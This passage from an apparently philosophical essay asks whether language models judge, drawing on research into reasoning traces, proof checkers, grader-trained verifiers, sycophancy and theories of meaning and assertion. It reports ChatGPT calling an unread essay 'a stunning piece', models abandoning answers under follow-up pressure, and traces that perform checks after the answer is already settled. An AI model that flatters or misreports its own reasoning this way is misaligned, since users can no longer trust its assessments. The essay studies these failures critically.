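A model may also write its checks after it has settled on an answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tracked how strongly the activations of nine models favoured the right answer at each step. The text often didn't match the activations on whether the model had reached its answer, and 58% of the mismatches were steps written while the internal signal was no longer changing. In 314 cases, the model's answer never changed during such steps, but this is nearly true by definition because the researchers selected steps where the signal hardly moved. Their better evidence is that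 replacing the text of these steps barely changed accuracy. But they measured commitment only to the right answer, so their method could easily miss a model that first settled on a wrong answer and then corrected it.

Models learn a surprising amount from examples that contain written checks, given that these checks rarely change answers. Kang and colleagues trained two models on chains cut off after the first or the sixth candidate answer, with the same total amount of text. The longer chains raised final accuracy by about 4 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. The researchers suggest that first answers improved because a chain with several checks shows several routes to the same answer.

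### Formal proof checkers

Lean is a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof has to be in a formal language, but if Lean accepts it, it is correct. Shao and colleagues mention another system, Seed-Prover, which writes proofs in this form and also solved five of the six Olympiad problems. In late 2026, Lean accepted several major proofs written by AI.

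A model that checks its own proof uses the same weights that produced it, so repeating the check may not help. Suppose each check has a 90% chance of missing a certain flaw. If the checks are independent, the chance that 64 checks all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. If they all miss it because of the same misconception, 64 checks are no better than one. One pass through the proof checker Lean is enough because its result doesn't depend on what the author believes, how confident the proof sounds or whose turn it appears in.

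This reliability covers only what someone has stated formally. Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and it can check that Canberra is the capital of Australia only by deriving it from premises that already settle the matter. In Newman's terms, Lean performs inference, which requires no understanding of what the symbols stand for. A verdict can evidently become much more reliable without coming any closer to what Newman called assent.

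### Whether a trained verdict follows the truth or the grader

A trained model's verdicts can track the truth only as closely as its grader did. Cobbe's verifiers learned from solutions graded by their final answers, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as good. DeepSeek's proof generator was graded by another model, and Liu's models were graded on their own consistency. If a grader is right about every training example, nobody can tell from those examples whether the trained model has learned to recognise truth or to produce whatever the grader rewards.

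People learn from fallible graders too. A student whose teacher believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will lose marks for writing "Canberra". She may write "Sydney" to get the marks, come to believe it, or remember where the parliament meets and conclude that the teacher is wrong. For Lonergan, only the last response would treat this as a question about Australia.

Good performance on unfamiliar material is some evidence that a model has learned more than what its grader tends to reward. Damani's model had received no rewards on the six other sets of questions, yet its confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A quirk of the training task would probably not have helped with school mathematics or obscure trivia. But the consistency of the model's outputs might have helped, and Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence tends to follow consistency when the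 topic is new.

Researchers could test this more directly with a deliberately flawed grader. They might train a model to verify algebra using a grader that labels solutions accurately, except that it accepts every solution that divides by a quantity that could be zero. After training, the model would probably accept such solutions too. If it still avoided the mistake in its own solutions, and a probe fitted before this training still classified the faulty solutions as wrong, training would have changed the model's verdict but left a separate evaluation intact. If the model's own solutions and the probe's classifications had changed along with the verdict, training would have altered the underlying evaluation too.

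## Whether anything without consciousness or understanding can judge

Some philosophers and scientists would deny that a model had judged anything, even if its verdicts depended on a separate internal evaluation, provided information beyond the answer's probability and changed what the model did next. They think judging requires consciousness, meaning or contact with evidence about the world, and that tests of behaviour and mechanism cannot show that a model has these.

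### Whether judging has to be conscious

The argument from consciousness has two premises:

1. Judging is a conscious act.
2. Nobody knows whether language models are conscious, and no test of behaviour or mechanism can settle the matter at present.
3. So no such test can at present show that a language model judges.

This conclusion is only about what people can know. Models might still judge, and the argument would no longer hold if someone found a reliable test for consciousness.

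The second premise is hard to dispute. People infer that others are conscious from what they say and do, and from the similarity of their brains. Models don't have brains, and they learned to talk about experience from people's descriptions of it, so what they say about it is weak evidence of whether they are conscious. Cappelen and Dever (2025) credit ChatGPT with a full mental life in *Going Whole Hog*, but even they decline to discuss consciousness. They think the question is too hard and doubt that the word refers to a single thing. They add that research on animal minds can make progress without deciding which animals are conscious.

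The first premise is Lonergan's view, and a functional account of judgment rejects it. On this account, just as anything that keeps time is a clock, whatever it is made of, any state is a judgment if it results from assessing whether the evidence is sufficient, settles a question, and then guides reasoning and action.

A hypothetical doctor examines scans, orders more tests when the evidence is thin and revises her diagnoses, but has no experience of doing any of this. A functionalist would say that she judges, while Lonergan would say that she doesn't, because she is never aware of having sufficient grounds. They could agree about everything she does, so their dispute is partly about the word "judge". But if that awareness helps people judge, as Lonergan thought, a system without it should either judge worse or have something else that serves the same function, and researchers could look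 for both.

Church Life Journal's *The Application of Bernard Lonergan's Cognitional Structure in Ethical AI* applies Lonergan's ideas to AI mainly as advice to the people who build and use it. Lonergan's precept "be reasonable", which corresponds to judgment, becomes advice to weigh the technology's benefits and risks. The article also claims, without argument, that AI of any sophistication lacks self-awareness and an "innate orientation toward truth and goodness". A follower of Lonergan could argue that a model answers "Is it so?" only when prompted and never wonders about anything. The experiments on Gemma complicate that argument because the model evaluated its answers before anyone asked for a verdict, though nothing in them suggests that it was wondering.

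### Whether a model's words mean anything

Another argument concerns what a verdict affirms:

1. To judge is to affirm or deny something that can be true or false.
2. Words express something true or false only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions.
3. Language models have no such intentions.
4. So a model's "Yes" affirms nothing, however reliable it is.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the second and third premises. In their main example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes a flying mammal is stuck there, though everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would still call her statement false, so the meaning of "bat" seems to depend on what she intended. They argue that this applies to all words, because the same marks could belong to endlessly many possible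 languages, and something has to settle which one a speaker is using. The intention doesn't have to be explicit, as long as Sita's thought about a mammal explains why she says "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a language model can determine what its words mean. Developers train models to predict tokens, and "bat" enters the model as the same list of numbers in both senses. If English words had different meanings but people wrote exactly the same texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights. Readers can still find a meaning in the output, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence. They call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn from it.

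Two papers dispute the second premise. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that meaning is "a low bar". They hold that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning when a chatbot outputs it, and that this requires no mind or intention. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from two older theories. Gareth Evans held that a name's meaning comes partly from a community's practice of using it, and Ruth Millikan held that a word's meaning depends on the history of its reproduction.

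Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word also requires an intention. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. But it is hard to believe that every meaningful sentence needs its own intention. A railway timetable generated by a program is false if a train leaves at a different time from the one listed, even if nobody has thought about that train. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the program's designers gave the timetable its meaning, but then they would have to explain why a model's developers cannot give meaning to its output.

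Part of their case for the third premise is also weaker than it looks. Although "bat" enters a model as the same numbers in both senses, attention makes the activations at "bat" differ after a passage about caves and a passage about cricket. This difference may not amount to an intention, but it can preserve the information about which kind of bat is relevant. The example of identical texts also doesn't set models apart from people. On many theories of meaning, a person raised where "water" named a different but indistinguishable liquid could have the same brain as someone raised here and still mean something else by the word.

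Even if Stone and Stojnić are right, models may not judge. They set aside whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital. In one of their examples, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent and gave it a link to one. ChatGPT called the essay "a stunning piece" without retrieving the text. The words were misleading because they had their ordinary meaning, but they weren't based on any assessment of the essay.

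### Whether the evaluation is only plausible wording

The argument from grounding allows that models may output meaningful sentences. It denies that they ever evaluate them:

1. To judge a claim is to check it against evidence about the world.
2. A language model produces all its output, including its verdicts, by estimating which words are likely to come next.
3. Estimating which words are likely is not checking a claim against evidence.
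4. So a model's verdicts are not judgments, even when they are correct.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation. They describe text generation as a random walk from token to token, in which true and false continuations differ only in how likely they are. They list seven differences between people and models, from perception to values. The most relevant here is metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, which they say models lack "entirely". They argue that a model always has to produce something, even where a person could withhold judgment.

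These claims cover a whole kind of system, not just the models of 2025. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that larger models, search tools and external memory make the output more convincing without adding any evaluation. They also say that epistemia "does not depend on error rates", so no level of accuracy would count against their view.

The third premise is the weak point. The best way to predict whether "Yes" or "No" follows a long sum is to do the sum, so prediction may involve checking. Cappelen and Dever use the name "just an X" fallacy for the common mistake of moving from "models predict text" to "models only predict text". A van Gogh painting is pigment in oil, but it is also a work of art. A novelist's writing could also be described as a random walk, since each possible next word has some probability given the pages she has already written. That description would be true but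 would leave out how she chooses her words.

The claim that models entirely lack metacognition is also too strong. In Gemma, internal signals predicted which errors the model would reject when the answer's log-probability could not, and steering changed how often the model abstained. A model must output some token, but it can still answer "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard such answers as wording with no confidence signal behind them, but the steering results are evidence against this. Those experiments don't show that the signal comes from checking evidence. It could come from something simpler, such as how familiar the topic is.

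### An experiment with news sites

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, tested whether models evaluate evidence in a practical task. They gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, whose experts assess sites against published standards. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it rated reliable, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about a third of those unreliable. The models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than other reliable sites.

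The researchers then gave models only a site's web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The homepage had evidently added little, which suggests that the models relied on what they had learned about the sites in training. Loru and colleagues count this as a reason to doubt that the models evaluated the content. But a well-read person could also rate a familiar newspaper from its name. That person would be remembering the newspaper's record, which is neither checking its current content nor choosing plausible words. Researchers could separate these possibilities by showing models one site's homepage under another site's address.

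In a further experiment, 50 non-experts and agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure on Italian news sites. They chose and ranked five of six criteria, read the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 sites that both groups rated, the agents identified every unreliable site but also rejected many reliable ones. The non-experts' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's.

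People and the agents both ranked factual accuracy first. Loru and colleagues suggest this choice probably reflects deliberation in people and learned word associations in the model, but the rankings can't distinguish the two explanations. Among the other criteria, people gave more weight to writing style and emotional language, and the agents to whether a site discloses its owners, as professional fact-checkers do. If relying on surface cues shows a lack of judgment, the people did worse by that standard. But the agents might only have been repeating standard advice about checking sources.

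The paper often hedges its claims about mechanism, and the models it tested are now old. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that AI judges built around experts' reasoning match the experts' consensus on the quality of sources cited in AI news reporting. That result won't persuade Quattrociocchi and colleagues, because they already accept that models can produce the right verdicts.

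### Treating behaviour as evidence of a mind

Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that ChatGPT understands questions, answers them and corrects its mistakes. They then argue that mental abilities are linked. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about it, and anything that knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, and actions involve intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent".

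They deny that this is a functional account, although it sounds like one. They treat behaviour as evidence of a mind, not as what it is to have a mind. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife, the mere possibility that he is innocent is no reason to stop suspecting him. Similarly, they argue that John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding them, shows only that evidence of understanding can mislead.

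The argument depends on how well people recognise minds. Cappelen and Dever put the success rate at well over 99%, and note that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled people only briefly. But that rate comes from experience with other people, animals, trees and refrigerators, none of which had learned from vast amounts of human writing to reply as a person would. ChatGPT's comments on Guinzburg's essay looked to her like a literary judgment. Cappelen and Dever would answer that poor performance doesn't show the absence of a mind, since children also make things up. That is fair, but the case still shows that the wording of a verdict is poor evidence that any evaluation took place.

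Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish a separate act of judgment. The network links answers to knowledge and belief, but it doesn't include a step where the model first considers a claim and then affirms it. Someone who thinks that forming a claim and accepting it are one act could agree with the whole argument.

### Whether a speaker must answer for what it affirms

A person who affirms a claim can be asked to defend it, and blamed for making it carelessly. The philosopher Robert Brandom, whom Schlangen (2025) quotes in a keynote talk on dialogue, treats asserting something as making a commitment that other members of a community recognise. If judging involves a similar commitment, a model might fail to judge because nobody can hold it to one.

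Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. A speaker's output must have the function of describing things, and those the speaker deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but not the second. Training penalises wrong answers, but a user who receives one cannot impose the penalty. A chatbot's apology does not meet the second requirement either. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots echo the form of human apologies and may not be the kind of agent that can apologise. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take a middle position and class chatbots as "proto-assertors".

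In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present-day models cannot assert because they lack discursive respect, his term for the disposition to take the other person's purpose into account and get things right for them. He defines assertion as requiring the ability to cooperate, and he holds that a cooperative speaker has this disposition. He also argues that anyone who receives discursive respect owes it in return. Users don't owe it to models, since someone can close the browser while a model is replying without owing it the explanation they would owe a friend if they walked away while the friend was mid-sentence. He concludes that models do not show users discursive respect.

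The last step is doubtful. Almotahari suggests that we owe this respect only to those whom disrespect can harm. A system could reliably take its users' purposes into account yet have no welfare to damage. We would then owe it no respect, even though it had the disposition. Almotahari would deny that such a disposition counts as respect, because real respect gives whoever has it a claim on others. But then his argument is about the moral status of models, and we learn little from it about how they produce their outputs.

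People can judge without asserting anything. A juror who makes up his mind has judged before he tells anyone, and nobody can sanction him for a conclusion they don't know about. So even if models cannot assert, they might still judge.

### Whether a verdict binds later answers

Part of commitment doesn't depend on other people. Someone who concludes that Canberra is the capital of Australia can't then treat Sydney as the capital unless they have changed their mind. Researchers can test whether a model's answers constrain it in this way.

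Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gave 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". He inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured the effect on the second:

coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

If the log-odds of a second "Yes" are 1.5 in one case and 0.5 in the other, the coupling is 1, and the probabilities are 82% and 62%. A positive coupling means that the first answer makes the second more likely to match it.

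The first answer affected the second, and Armstrong traced this effect to a single direction in each model's activations. Within each model, the same direction was involved for questions about activities, foods, animals and social groups. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect in every model, whereas removing a random direction left at least 75% in the chat models.

So earlier answers do influence later ones, but this influence doesn't closely resemble commitment. What a "Yes" commits someone to depends on what follows from it, whereas most of this effect passes through one general direction. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, pushing along that direction moved the second answer the opposite way on 96% of questions, and changing only the system prompt reversed the sign of the circuit that reads it. Rewording the instructions should not reverse the implications of a person's conclusion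 about chess. Armstrong also chose the first answers himself, so the models were responding to answers they might never have given.

A test of commitment could use a question where only one of the answers settles a second question. Every mammal is an animal, so answering "Yes" to "Is a whale a mammal?" requires answering "Yes" to "Is a whale an animal?", but answering "No" leaves the second question open. A general tendency to repeat the first answer would make a model more likely to answer "No" to the second question after answering "No" to the first. A real commitment to the first answer would not have this effect.

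*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) used answers that models had produced themselves, including some that appeared in only a minority of samples. For example, a conversation might contain the answer "Sydney" from a model that usually answers "Canberra". After a follow-up message, models tended to return to their usual answer. In nine of ten models the shift was between 32.5 and 76.8 percentage points, and it hardly depended on the message's content. The models' general tendencies therefore mattered more than the answer they had just given. This may also help explain why Gemma 3 12B never changed a visible answer when it received no advice, since most of those answers were probably its usual ones.

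*Who Flips?* (2026) found that models that expressed more uncertainty at first were more likely to give way to a counterargument. This is a correlation, but it fits the same explanation, because a weak tendency should be easier to overturn than a strong one.

A model's verdict affects a new conversation only if the software copies the earlier text into the prompt or developers train the model on it. The model will often repeat the verdict because its weights are the same, not because it gave that verdict before. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that sampling can lead a model to give contradictory answers to the same question on different occasions. Sita, by contrast, can choose among several sentences that all express the same belief.

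That contrast is real, but a single verdict could still be a judgment. A woman with severe memory loss who forgets each evening what she concluded that day has still made judgments, though she can't answer for them later. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a forum post, suggests that language models may be the first case of something that can reason but can't be held responsible.

### What evidence could change

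Evidence could help most to resolve the dispute over grounding. If a model's verdicts on news sites depended only on the relevant facts, regardless of the page's wording or address, it would be much less credible that the model merely responds to plausible wording. Evidence could also show whether a model's verdicts commit it to what follows from them, and whether its activations distinguish the two kinds of bat in a way that explains its output. Future systems might differ from present ones on all of these points.

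Experiments on models cannot settle whether an unconscious system that did all this would be judging, whether meaning requires intentions, or whether a judge must be something that can be blamed. These disputes are largely about what the words "judgment" and "meaning" should cover. Two people could agree on every measurement of a model that rejects "Sydney" for good reasons and still disagree about whether to call its "No" a judgment.
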